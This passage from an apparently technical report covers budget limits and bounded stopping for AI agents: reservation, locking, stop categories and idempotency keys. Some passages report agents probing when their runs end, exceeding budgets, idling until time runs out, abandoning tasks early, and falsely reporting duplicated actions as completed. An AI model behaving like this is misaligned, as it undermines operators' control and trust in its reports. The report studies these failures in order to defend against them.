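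Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a newer control, still in beta, that covers a whole agent run. The customer sets a total, and the model is shown a countdown as it works. The total is advisory, so it cannot replace a reservation. In Anthropic's example for Claude Opus 5.5, the task budget is 64,000 tokens and the output ceiling is 128,000, so an orchestrator would have to reserve twice the whole task's budget for the output of a single call.

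### The price of reserving too much

According to the summary of Khan's paper, the default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls with very high estimates raises the average. The excess is returned after each call, but near the end of the budget it causes the orchestrator to refuse calls that would have fitted.

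One of Khan's trials shows the effect. An agent had 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The tool served 22 tasks, refused the other 18 and ended with 4.04 cents spent. The served tasks cost about 0.18 cents each on average, while reservations averaged 5.64 times the cost, or roughly 1.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would probably have paid for five more tasks, but it was too little to cover the reservation for one.

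A cap that works by reservation therefore has to be higher than the expected bill. Chen and colleagues give the exact requirement for calls made one after another. The starting credit must cover the total actual cost and, before each call, everything spent so far plus that call's full quote. If three calls cost 10 cents each but are quoted at 40 cents each, the bill is 30 cents, but the run needs 60 cents of starting credit because 20 cents have already been spent when the last call reserves 40.

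Better estimates reduce the waste. An estimator that adjusts to past calls brought Khan's median down to 2.11 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought it down to 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call. Over fifty calls, that adds 47 to 87 seconds, which is short enough for many background jobs.

### When two agents read the same balance

Agents that share a budget can exceed it even if each one checks the balance before making a call. Suppose the cap is $1.00, a run has spent $0.90, and two sub-agents each want to make a call that costs $0.08. The first reads the balance, finds that its call would bring the total to $0.98, and sends it. Before the cost of that call is recorded, the second reads the same $0.90 balance and sends its own call, which brings the total to $1.06. If ten sub-agents did this, the total would be $1.70.

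Programmers call this a race condition. Each sub-agent's check was correct when it was made, and the error does not appear in any test with one agent. To prevent it, the program must check and reserve in a single step that no other sub-agent can interrupt. A lock does this by making other sub-agents wait until the one holding it has finished. The second sub-agent then finds 2 cents unspent and cannot proceed. *Agent libOS* distinguishes a preliminary check, which rejects requests that cannot succeed but sets nothing aside, from a reservation. Two agents can both pass the preliminary check, so only the reservation enforces the cap.

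Khan tested the race with three sub-agents running at once on Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran 30 trials of each arrangement. Each call used 23 units, and the tool's estimate was 31.

| Arrangement | Budget | Sub-agents admitted | Units spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared, with lock and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
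| Divided equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The trials again ran at temperature 0, so they show how the race can happen, but not how often it occurs in practice. The race appeared whenever the three calls together used more than the budget. The safe arrangements all did less work at the lower budget. Sixty units would have covered two calls, but two reservations of 31 come to 62. If a refused sub-agent had waited for the first call to settle, 37 units would have been left, enough for its reservation.

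A lock works only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan's tool is written in Rust, whose compiler can ensure that only one part of a program holds a given value. The compiler rejected three attempts to reproduce the unlocked version. This protection covers only one running program, so agents spread over several machines need a shared ledger, which Khan outlines but did not build.

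### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Ye and Tan state a conservation law: the budgets a parent agent gives its sub-agents may not add up to more than the parent's own. That total has to be compared with what the parent has left. A parent that has spent $0.90 of its $1.00 has $0.10 to cover both its sub-agents' budgets and its own further spending. If every agent follows this rule and stays within its own budget, the whole tree stays within the first agent's budget. *Agent libOS* adds a second safeguard by charging each expense to the agent that incurred it and to all of that agent's ancestors.

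Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10–15% of the budget for coordination and surprises, and dividing the rest among the sub-agents either equally, by expected difficulty, or by negotiation. With a $1.00 budget, a 10% reserve and three sub-agents whose tasks are weighted 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 45, 30 and 15 cents. If the first sub-agent finishes after spending 20 cents, its remaining 25 cents return to the reserve, and the parent agent then has 35 cents for any sub-agent that needs more.

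Fixed shares can leave money unused. If 10 cents is split equally between two sub-agents, neither can make an 8-cent call, though a shared pool would have paid for one. But a shared pool goes to whichever sub-agents ask first. When Khan let four sub-agents draw on a common $0.05, they got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. The total stayed within the cap, but an operator who needed all four results might have preferred fixed shares.

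The rule must also stop a sub-agent that runs out from restarting under a new name with a fresh budget, which would largely defeat the limit on each grant. Chen and colleagues tie each grant to the sub-task, so retries, restarts and new identities do not bring another grant.

### The Agent Contracts experiments

Ye and Tan tested their framework, Agent Contracts, in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. In one, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, on 70 programming problems. The agents attempted each problem once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the limits, average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and its variance fell by a factor of 525. The number of problems solved fell from 42 (60.0%) to 37 (52.9%). The difference was not statistically significant,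 but with only 70 problems, a real loss of that size could easily go undetected.

The token budget probably had little to do with the saving. The limited agents used about 7% of their 50,000-token budget on average, and their use varied so little that few, if any, can have come near the limit. They also had half as many rounds and received regular messages about their remaining budget, and either difference could explain the saving. The experiment is decent evidence for limiting rounds of revision but weak evidence about enforcing a token limit.

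Another experiment gave a model 50 logic puzzles under time limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds, with more reasoning at each longer limit. The success rate rose from 70% to 76% and then 86%, which Ye and Tan read as a trade-off between resources and quality. But 26%, 14% and 10% of the runs timed out. If every timeout counted as a failure, the runs that finished succeeded about 95%, 88% and 96% of the time, so the extra reasoning made no clear difference to them. In a smaller experiment with 24 crisis communication tasks, agents with limits used 23% fewer tokens at similar quality. One agent without limits kept evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything.

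In the remaining experiment, which bears most directly on enforcement, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics, with budgets that together could not exceed 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law. Yet in one of these trials, the monitor halted the agent mentioned earlier at 56,000 tokens, on a budget of 40,000. They present the halt as proof that enforcement works as designed, and it did keep the agent from going further. But if the monitor checked after every action, as they describe, the last action alone must have used more than 16,000 tokens, over 40% of the agent's budget. Given a sound estimate, reserving tokens in advance would have blocked that call before it was sent.

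Both results can be true because the law, as enforced, applies to the budgets handed out, not the tokens used. The allocations added up correctly, but if the other two agents had used their remaining 60,000 tokens, the three would have used 116,000. An operator who checks only after tokens are used would have to reserve enough of the parent's budget to cover one oversized call by every sub-agent that may be running.

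## What should a system do when a limit is reached?

Ye and Tan's monitor halted its runaway agent outright, but an orchestrator can instead let running calls finish, ask the model for a closing summary, hand over any finished work, switch to a cheaper model, or wait for a person. The right choice depends on what happens to half-finished work, so one run may need different responses at different stages.

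### Six possible responses

| Response | What it preserves | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the run at once | The remaining budget, and safety from further actions | Unsaved work, and any knowledge of whether the last call took effect |
| Refuse new calls and let current ones end | Results the operator is already paying for | Time, and control over a slow or harmful call |
| Allow one closing turn | A readable account of what is done and what remains | The price of one more call, and some accuracy, because the model may describe the work wrongly |
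| Return a marked partial result | Every finished item | The unfinished items, and most of the benefit if nobody reads the mark |
| Switch to a cheaper model | The chance of a complete result | Quality, often with no sign of where it dropped |
| Pause for a person's decision | The saved state, and the choice of what to do next | Time, which is expensive if something is half-changed |

An orchestrator can combine several of these. For the invoice agent, it could refuse new lookups, wait for the current one to finish, and then return a list of 60 checked and 40 unchecked invoices. Ordinary software can compile that list from the saved results without calling the model, which uses no tokens and avoids the risk of the model summarizing the results incorrectly. Returning partial results works only if the task divides into separate items. Half an essay or half a software repair may be useless,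 even if the orchestrator clearly marks it as incomplete.

A closing turn comes when calls cost the most. At the end of the earlier hundred-step run on Claude Opus 5, a closing turn would send 152,000 tokens and cost about 8 cents with a working cache or 95 cents without one. Unless the orchestrator has reserved this money, the closing turn itself will exceed the limit.

Switching to a cheaper model can also cost more at first. GPT-5.4 mini is much cheaper per token than Opus 5, but it has none of the run's text in its cache. Reading 152,000 tokens costs 11.4 cents on the smaller model, compared with 7.6 cents for a cached read on Opus 5. Any saving on input can come only from later calls, so a switch makes sense at a soft limit, while the budget still covers several more steps. The result should state which model did which part.

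A system that pauses at a limit needs a person who can respond and a default action in case nobody does. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* recommends rehearsed instructions that staff can follow without the agent's infrastructure. It warns that companies sometimes store these instructions in a system that depends on the same infrastructure, so nobody can reach them during an outage.

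### Weighing the cost of stopping against the cost of continuing

The operator can choose between stopping at once and carrying out a few closing steps by comparing their costs. Let L be the loss if the run stops now, including the damage that half-finished changes do until someone repairs them. Let R be the loss that would remain after the closing steps, p the chance that the steps work, and c the most they could cost, counting both money and any harm they might do. The closing steps are worth carrying out if

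p(L − R) > c.

The operator has to set the list of closing steps before the run starts. Otherwise the system could count almost any further work as closing, because another step might always improve the result.

For the invoice agent, L is small if the company holds payment on unchecked invoices. If the run stops after 60 invoices, the other 40 are delayed by perhaps a day while a clerk or a new run finishes the job. If the company pays unchecked invoices automatically, L could be large, but making payment wait for the check is much cheaper than letting the agent overspend.

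Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing when an agent is changing a live system. Bilal and colleagues point out that a network has to keep working while its configuration changes, so finding the new configuration is only part of the problem. Suppose an agent is moving a company's web traffic from a failing link to a backup, and it reaches its $5 limit after withdrawing the old route but before announcing the new one. If the orchestrator kills the agent then, customers cannot reach the site until an engineer steps in.

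If this takes 20 minutes and the outage costs $300 a minute, L is $6,000. Announcing the new route and checking it would take two calls costing at most $1, and a mistaken command could prolong the outage and cost another $1,500. If the steps have a 90% chance of working and leave no further loss, the left side of the rule is $5,400 and the right side is $1,501, so the orchestrator should finish the change.

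It may be better still to restore the old route, if the failing link still carries some traffic. Ordinary software can do that from a saved configuration, without the model that has just run out of budget. Bilal and colleagues would tie such duties to an agent's authority, so that each level of autonomy has its own execution budget and requirements for undoing changes.

The dilemma should seldom arise, because the orchestrator can check the budget before the dangerous part begins. If withdrawing a route, announcing a new one and undoing both could cost $2 in total, the agent should not withdraw the route when only $1 is left. The operator has to mark such sequences in advance, because an orchestrator that receives only individual tool calls cannot detect that two of them belong together.

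The rule also covers an agent that an attacker may have hijacked. Nobody can bound the harm such an agent might do in its final steps, so c is unknown and the agent has to stop. If this leaves the network half-changed, a person or a fixed program has to repair it.

### Precedents from older engineering

Unix systems such as Linux have long let users limit a program's processor time. On Linux, a program that reaches its soft limit receives a signal that ends it by default. The programmer can instead write a handler that catches the signal, saves the work and lets the program continue. The signal then returns every second until the program reaches its hard limit, when the system kills it with a signal that no program can catch. A program can raise its soft limit as far as the hard limit, but it needs special privileges to raise the hard limit.

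An agent's orchestrator can copy this arrangement by giving the agent a warning it may act on and a cut-off it cannot change. The Unix limit on processor time is not enough, because it counts only the time a program spends computing, and an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model on somebody else's computer. The agent could run up a large bill while using only a few seconds of local processor time.

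Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, limits how long a program can take to shut down. It first sends the program a request to stop, and after a grace period, 30 seconds by default, it kills whatever is still running. Time spent on any clean-up command the operator has attached counts toward this period. A program that needs 45 seconds to save its work will lose some of it unless the operator sets a longer period.

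A system's response to a resource limit depends on the resource. A program that reaches its processor limit runs more slowly, while one that exceeds its memory limit may be terminated immediately. The difference makes sense because a program can wait for processor time, but the memory it already holds is unavailable to everything else on the machine. Similarly, an agent's run can wait if it has reached a rate limit, but not if it has spent its money.

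IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

A heavy spinning part may coast for a long time after its power is cut, so using the motor to brake it first can be safer. The standard allows categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, but not category 2, which leaves the power on, so the machine could move again.

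For an agent, killing the run resembles category 0, and giving it a closing turn before halting it resembles category 1. A pause resembles category 2 if the agent keeps its passwords and access keys while it waits. A pause is therefore fine for an agent that has only run out of money, but an operator who suspects the agent is doing harm should also withdraw its access.

### What a system can undo

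Ethereum, a public ledger whose computers also run programs, goes further and undoes what a program did before reaching its limit. Each instruction has a price in a unit called gas, and the sender of a transaction sets the most gas it may use. If the gas runs out, the ledger discards every change the program made, but the sender still pays for the gas because the computers have already run the instructions.

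Programs on Ethereum can call one another, and a called program that runs out of gas loses only its own changes. Since 2016, the caller has had to keep at least one sixty-fourth of its remaining gas. A caller with 64,000 units left can pass on at most 63,000, which leaves it 1,000 to respond with if the call fails. An agent that delegates work needs a similar reserve, though a sixty-fourth of its budget may be too small for even one model call.

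The reversal works because the ledger contains both the old state and every change to it, and nobody outside can act on an unfinished transaction's changes. An orchestrator can also reverse changes to anything it fully controls, for example by discarding edits to a private copy of some files or cancelling a database transaction before it commits.

The orchestrator cannot undo a sent email, because the message is on the recipient's server and the recipient may already have read it and acted on it. If the orchestrator restores its own records to the moment before the email, they will be wrong, and an agent that resumes from them may send the email again. A follow-up message can correct the first one, and a refund can return a payment, but these are new actions with their own consequences, and they do not erase the effects of the first action.

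The orchestrator can get some of Ethereum's protection by delaying external effects. The invoice agent could write its four hundred emails as drafts, and the orchestrator could send them only when the run has finished and passed its checks. If the budget runs out at draft 250, nobody outside has received anything. This fails when the agent needs a supplier's answer to continue, because that email has to go out during the run.

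### Which end state the orchestrator should record

After stopping the run, the orchestrator has to record how it ended. Ye and Tan describe each run by a contract, a formal statement of its inputs, outputs, tools, limits and success test. A contract starts as drafted, when someone has set its terms but nothing is running. It becomes active when the orchestrator reserves resources and starts monitoring. From there it can move to four end states:

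| End state | Condition for entering it |
|---|---|
| Fulfilled | The weighted success conditions reach the required score |
| Violated | Use of some resource is equal to or above its budget |
| Expired | The run has lasted longer than its allowed duration |
| Terminated | Someone outside the run has cancelled it |

The four conditions do not guarantee Ye and Tan's claim that every contract reaches exactly one of these end states, which would let the orchestrator always know when to release resources and what to log. The earlier agent that finished in the last of its ten rounds is both fulfilled and violated. If its last call also ran past the time limit while someone pressed cancel, all four conditions hold at the next check. Four independent conditions can hold in 15 combinations, not counting the case where none does, and only four of those give a single end state.

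Under the written definitions, a fulfilled contract is one that met its success test within all its limits, so a contract that breached a limit should not count as fulfilled even if it passed the test. But the definitions also treat any breach of a resource or time limit as a violation, so every expired contract also counts as violated.

A contract can also fit none of the end states. Suppose an agent returns a wrong answer with half its budget left and makes no more calls. It has not succeeded, exceeded a limit or been cancelled. The contract stays active until its time runs out, and the orchestrator then records it as expired, even though the agent did not fail for lack of time.

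Both problems disappear if the orchestrator takes a single reading of the resource totals, the clock, the cancellation flag and the success test, and applies the first rule that fits:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, record it as terminated.
2. If use of any resource is strictly above its budget, record it as violated.
3. If the run has lasted too long, record it as expired.
4. If the success test passes, record it as fulfilled, even if the agent used exactly its full budget.
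5. If some resource has nothing left, record the run as exhausted.
6. If the agent has finished without passing, record it as failed.

The last two states are additions to Ye and Tan's life cycle. An operator could reasonably use a different order, for instance by putting success ahead of a cancellation that arrived in the same second, as long as the order is fixed in advance. The orchestrator should also record the result of the success test separately from the end state, so that work that passes the test but goes over budget appears as both a violation and a success. If a model judges the success test, the orchestrator has to set aside money for that call before the run reaches its limit.

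### Telling the agent how much is left

An agent that knows its remaining budget might plan better and have to be stopped less often. TALE, a 2024 framework, applies this idea to reasoning problems by including a token budget in the prompt. According to Ye and Tan, it cut token use by 68% and accuracy by less than 5%, but models often exceeded the budget when it was tight.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to agents that search the web. They first gave the agent brief advice on how to behave at different budget levels. After each tool result, a tracker then showed it how many calls it had used and how many remained. They compared agents with and without the tracker on three sets of difficult questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points in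 all nine combinations of model and question set. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between the three runs behind each average, but their consistent direction is encouraging.

The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find online, show what the tracker changed:

| Calls allowed per tool | Tracker | Accuracy | Searches made | Cost per question |
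|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 cents |

Without the tracker, raising the allowance from 30 to 100 calls hardly changed the number of searches. The agents gave up or settled on an answer with most of their allowance unused. With the tracker, an agent allowed ten calls was as accurate as an agent without it allowed 100, and cost 31% less. But it cost 31% more than an agent without the tracker that was also allowed ten calls. The tracker made the agent use its allowance better, but operators should not expect it to lower their bill.

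Regular updates seem more useful than a single notice at the start. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated with each other under a time limit. They often did much better when they received the remaining time at every turn than when they knew only the total. Under a limit on turns, they reached a deal almost every time, probably because an agent can count the turns in its own text but can't tell from it how many seconds have passed.

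The best recent evidence on current models concerns time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task at three different lengths, in separate runs. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the request:

| Agent | Early | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
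| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 4% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13% | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 63% | 34% |

Fable's running time depended mostly on the task. It usually ran over when asked to work for the shortest periods. When asked to work for the longest, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after less than a third of the requested period. Swapping Fable's and Astra's harnesses changed the results much less than changing the model did, so better orchestration alone would probably not fix the problem.

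Astra kept time well, but it did not always work for the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 of its on-time runs on agentic tasks. In 11 it was still working towards the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then slept until the time was up. An operator who rents a machine by the hour would pay for that sleep and get nothing from it.

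These agents were asked to work for a full period, not to stay under a maximum. An agent told to take at most 20 minutes might behave better, and it would be free to finish early. The late runs are still informative because the agents could check a clock and overran anyway. On one question, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after fifteen.

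### Poor forecasts and work cut short

Knowing the remaining budget helps an agent only if it can also estimate how much it still needs. *BAGEN* tested this by recording complete runs and then showing the same model its own progress, turn by turn. The model had to estimate a range for the tokens or other resources still needed, or label the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of five models and four environments, estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that later failed, the models still labeled the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

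The orchestrator could still use the answer "impossible" as a reason to stop early. According to *BAGEN*'s figures, this would have saved 28% of the tokens in failed runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and 64% with GPT-5.2 Instant. It would also have ended some runs that were going to succeed, lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points across the models. The savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the question at every turn. Because some "impossible" answers are wrong, pausing the run or doing a check that uses few resources seems wiser than ending it.

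Time forecasts err in the opposite direction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that 83% of Sol's forecasts of its own running time were too long, as were 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different models and measured different resources. But an operator cannot correct an agent's estimates by always adding a fixed margin.

Agents can also rush when they are near a limit or believe they are. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes moving the company's coding agent to a new model. The model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it appeared to judge that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining space were precise but consistently too low. Instructions at the start of the prompt were not enough, and Cognition had to repeat them at the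 end. Enabling a window of one million tokens while having the orchestrator cap use at 200,000 worked well. Anthropic acknowledges in its guidance that Claude may start to wrap up work as it approaches the context limit, and suggests telling the model if the harness will condense or save the text.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured a related behaviour they call context anxiety, in which a model abandons a task, claiming it lacks the tokens to finish. They gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. Context anxiety accounted for 73.4% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% of those by DeepSeek R1, but 10.7% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models overestimated the tokens involved by about 24% in attempts that showed context anxiety, and underestimated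 them by 19% in the others.

It is plausible but unproven that overestimating causes models to give up. The models gave their estimates after finishing, so a model that had already given up may have given a high estimate to match. Some refusals may also have been reasonable. The hardest puzzles take 4,095 moves, and if each move takes ten tokens to write, the solution alone would use about 41,000 of the 60,000 tokens available to the models with the tightest limits.

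These results suggest that giving an agent an accurate, regular count is better than leaving it to guess. Liu and colleagues' agents stopped early because they did not know how much they had left, and Cognition's stopped early because the model misjudged it. But most of the evidence on rushing comes from 2025 models, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests of newer models had no hard cap. Operators should therefore compare their own agents' work with and without a countdown before relying on one.

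### Why a warning cannot replace a hard limit

Ye and Tan's runaway agent exceeded its budget even though its prompt stated the figure. Claude is built to follow a budget countdown, but Anthropic states that it may still exceed a task budget during an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt than to complete. Finishing the action can be sensible, as with the half-changed network, but it lets the model decide how much of the operator's money to spend.

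An agent can also stay within its countdown and still exceed a limit in dollars, because the countdown may not measure what is billed. Anthropic's task budget counts each piece of text once, when the model first reads or writes it, but the text is billed again at every call. The earlier hundred-step run would use at most about 152,000 tokens of a task budget, but its billed input would be 7.6 million tokens.

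A warning also works only if the agent cooperates, and an attacker may be able to prevent that through the text the agent reads. Even without an attacker, an agent may treat a limit as something to investigate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. The agents were apparently from internal OpenAI runs. The system therefore has to keep the counter and the power to stop the run where the agent cannot change them.

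The warning is still useful as preparation for the stop. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown*, the documentation of an orchestrator for coding agents, describes a line at the top of each message that gives the remaining tokens, dollars and steps. The line is meant to let the model finish in an orderly way before the separate budget enforcer kills the process. The warning has to come while enough budget remains for the agent to act on it. If the cap is $5 and a closing turn could cost $1, ordinary work has to end at $4, so a warning at $4.90 comes too late.

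## How can a stop stay bounded while work is under way?

When an agent reaches a hard limit, some of its calls may still be in flight, meaning the orchestrator has sent them but does not yet know the outcome. The orchestrator usually cannot take them back, so the stop takes time, may cost more money and may still change things outside the system. In bounded stopping, the operator knows the maximum time, cost and extent of outside changes before the run starts. All three limits count from the trigger, the moment when the orchestrator stops accepting ordinary work.

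### Time, spending and external effects

Call timeouts limit how long a stop can take. Every call in flight started before the trigger, so if no call may take longer than 120 seconds, the orchestrator waits at most 120 seconds after the trigger. The stop's total time limit is that wait plus the time allowed for clean-up.

For spending, the most that can follow the trigger is P + W. P is the total of the reservations for calls in flight, and W is the wind-down reserve, which is budget the orchestrator keeps back from ordinary work to pay for an orderly stop. To stay within a cap H after settled spending of S, the orchestrator accepts an ordinary call with a maximum cost of q only if

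S + P + q ≤ H − W.

The limit on external effects is a count of every effect that calls in flight could still cause and every effect that the permitted clean-up actions could have. A single call that emails four hundred suppliers counts as four hundred effects.

For example, an agent that pays refunds to a shop's customers might have a $10.00 cap on its running costs. The refunds are external effects and need their own limit. The run keeps $0.50 of the cap as a wind-down reserve, so ordinary work may take the total to $9.50. It has settled $8.90 and holds $0.60 in reservations for calls in flight. The agent now requests a call that could cost $0.20. The orchestrator refuses because 8.90 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 9.70, which is over the $9.50 limit. It could queue the call in case the others cost less than their reservations, but this operator has chosen to stop at the first refusal.

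One of the calls in flight is the request to pay refund 131. The others are calls to the model, which change nothing outside. The operator's clean-up list has three entries:

| Work after the trigger | Most it can cost | Most time | External effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls in flight, including refund 131 | $0.60 | 120 s | 1 |
| Up to five lookups of a refund's status | $0.05 | 10 s | 0 |
| One closing summary by the model | $0.44 | 15 s | 0 |
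| One message to the refunds clerk | $0.01 | 5 s | 1 |
| Total | $1.10 | 150 s | 2 |

The worst-case total is $8.90 + $1.10 = $10.00. Both deductions in the rule matter. If the check had left out the calls in flight, it would have arrived at $9.10 and allowed the new call. If it had left out the wind-down reserve, it would have compared $9.70 with $10.00 and also allowed the call, and the clean-up could then have taken the run to $10.20.

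Most of the reserve pays for the summary, so the operator has to budget for the longest text the run can accumulate. If ordinary software wrote the clerk's message from saved results instead, a reserve of six cents would be enough.

Results that arrive during the stop should be stored, not returned to the model, which would probably request another call. Chen and colleagues treat running a tool, delivering its result and calling the model again as separate steps, so that the orchestrator can interrupt at each one. In their design, a sub-task that has used up its budget is frozen and gets no new work.

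### What happened to refund 131?

Suppose 120 seconds pass and the payment service has not responded. If the request never reached the service, the refund still has to be sent. If the service paid the refund but its reply was lost, the orchestrator should record the payment and not send it again. The orchestrator cannot yet tell which happened, so the outcome is unknown. *Agent libOS* sets the rule that a missing response, a timeout or the termination of a process is never evidence that the action did not happen.

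Chen and colleagues allow a retry if the orchestrator has confirmed that the operation did not execute, and forbid one if it has confirmed that the operation did. If the outcome is unknown, the orchestrator must check a trusted record before retrying or giving up. For a refund, that record could be the payment service's own list of refunds. Without this check, retrying would pay some customers twice, and giving up would leave others unpaid.

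A lookup that finds refund 131 settles the matter. One that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the service may still be processing the request, or its list may be a few minutes out of date. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, tested how models choose between retrying, waiting and stopping after such a lookup. Applied to refund 131, their scoring gives these numbers of refunds paid:

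| Response to an empty lookup | Never executed | Still in progress | Paid, but not yet listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again under the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with no key or a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave it open for someone to resolve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Record it as finished | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request. The last two rows result in the same payments, but in the first column the last row also leaves a false record, so nobody will look for the unpaid customer.

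Without a key, checking more carefully does not solve the problem. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by comparing two cases that look identical from outside. In the first, the request has vanished, so the customer gets the refund only if the orchestrator sends the request again. Suppose it always does so within ten minutes of the timeout. In the second, the original request is still waiting somewhere and will execute later. Every lookup comes back empty until then, so the orchestrator again resends the request. If the service's list lags by two minutes, any original that executes more than 12 minutes after the timeout becomes a second refund, and waiting longer before resending raises that threshold but does not remove it.

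If the service guaranteed to finish or drop every request within 60 seconds of the timeout, then with the same two-minute lag, a lookup 180 seconds after the timeout would be conclusive. Li notes that few services document such a guarantee. The 180-second wait also would not fit into this operator's 30 seconds of clean-up. The operator would have to either accept a stop of up to 330 seconds (120 for the call, 180 for the wait and 30 for clean-up) or end the run on time, with refund 131 marked as unknown and passed to the clerk. Ending on time is usually better, since the clerk can make the same lookup an hour later without prolonging the run.

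Li also tested nine recent models in simulated services, over 25,930 trials with injected faults. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in just 0.5% of trials. When the request was still in flight, the same models duplicated it in 56%. In 90% of all trials with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. These percentages don't measure how often such faults occur in ordinary use. They suggest that a better model will fix the first problem but not the second, though the figures for in-flight requests differ a good deal between models. Liu, Liu and Lu quote 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra from Li's tables.

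### Idempotency keys

The sender attaches an idempotency key to a request, and the service stores the key with the result. If a second request has the same key, the service returns the first result instead of repeating the action. This works even if the original is still in progress, provided the service matches the two requests. When Li's simulated services accepted keys on every action that changed something, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of trials. According to *RetryBench*, none of the 432 late requests that Li's agents repeated under the original key produced a duplicate.

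Keys also make the stop easier to bound. The operator can add "send again under the original key" to the clean-up list without raising the limit of two external effects, because refund 131 already counts toward it.

The key has to stay the same across attempts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time, rounded to an interval. If the interval is an hour, a refund sent at 10:59 and repeated at 11:01 gets two different keys, so the repeat isn't caught as a duplicate. The same happens if a replacement agent with a new identity takes over. If the time is left out, two separate $20 refunds to the same customer could share a key, and the second would never go out. It seems safer for the orchestrator to create one key when it first accepts the operation, save it before sending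 anything, and use it for every attempt.

The orchestrator should also attach the key, rather than leaving that to the agent. In Li's trials with keys, all the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. In *RetryBench*, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key and an irrelevant one. When they labelled the irrelevant key a "candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong one in 11 and left the operation unresolved in 19. When they labelled it an "alternative key string", Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40. The larger models, Sol and Terra, got it right every time. This was an artificial test with reasoning switched off, but an operator gains nothing by leaving the choice to the model.

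Services keep keys for a limited time. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, repeating a request with the same key returns the first result for 24 hours by default. If the refund agent stops on Friday evening and somebody resumes it on Monday, the old key no longer prevents a second payment. By then, looking up the original payment is much more reliable than it was two minutes after the timeout, so the person should do that first.

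Many services do not accept keys. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common way to send them over the web, but their October 2025 text was a draft due to expire in April 2026. Without keys, *Verified Tool Calls* relies on a check before each retry and acknowledges that this leaves "a small window" for duplicates. Li's proof suggests that the window lasts as long as the slowest request, so it may not be small. Some actions, such as refunds in Li's simulated billing service, need no key because repeating them changes nothing. A real service may also reject a second full refund of the same charge, but it may well pay a repeated partial refund, because two partial refunds can both be valid.

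### Undoing a half-finished sequence

Each refund also takes three steps. The agent marks the return as accepted, then pays the customer, then sends a confirmation email. If the run stops after the first step, the shop's records show an accepted return, but the customer has not been paid.

Database researchers faced this problem long before agents existed. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all, and a long one can hold up others who need the same data. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run between them. The database system guarantees that it will either complete the whole sequence or run compensating transactions to amend the part already done. The refund agent compensates for accepting a return by reopening it.

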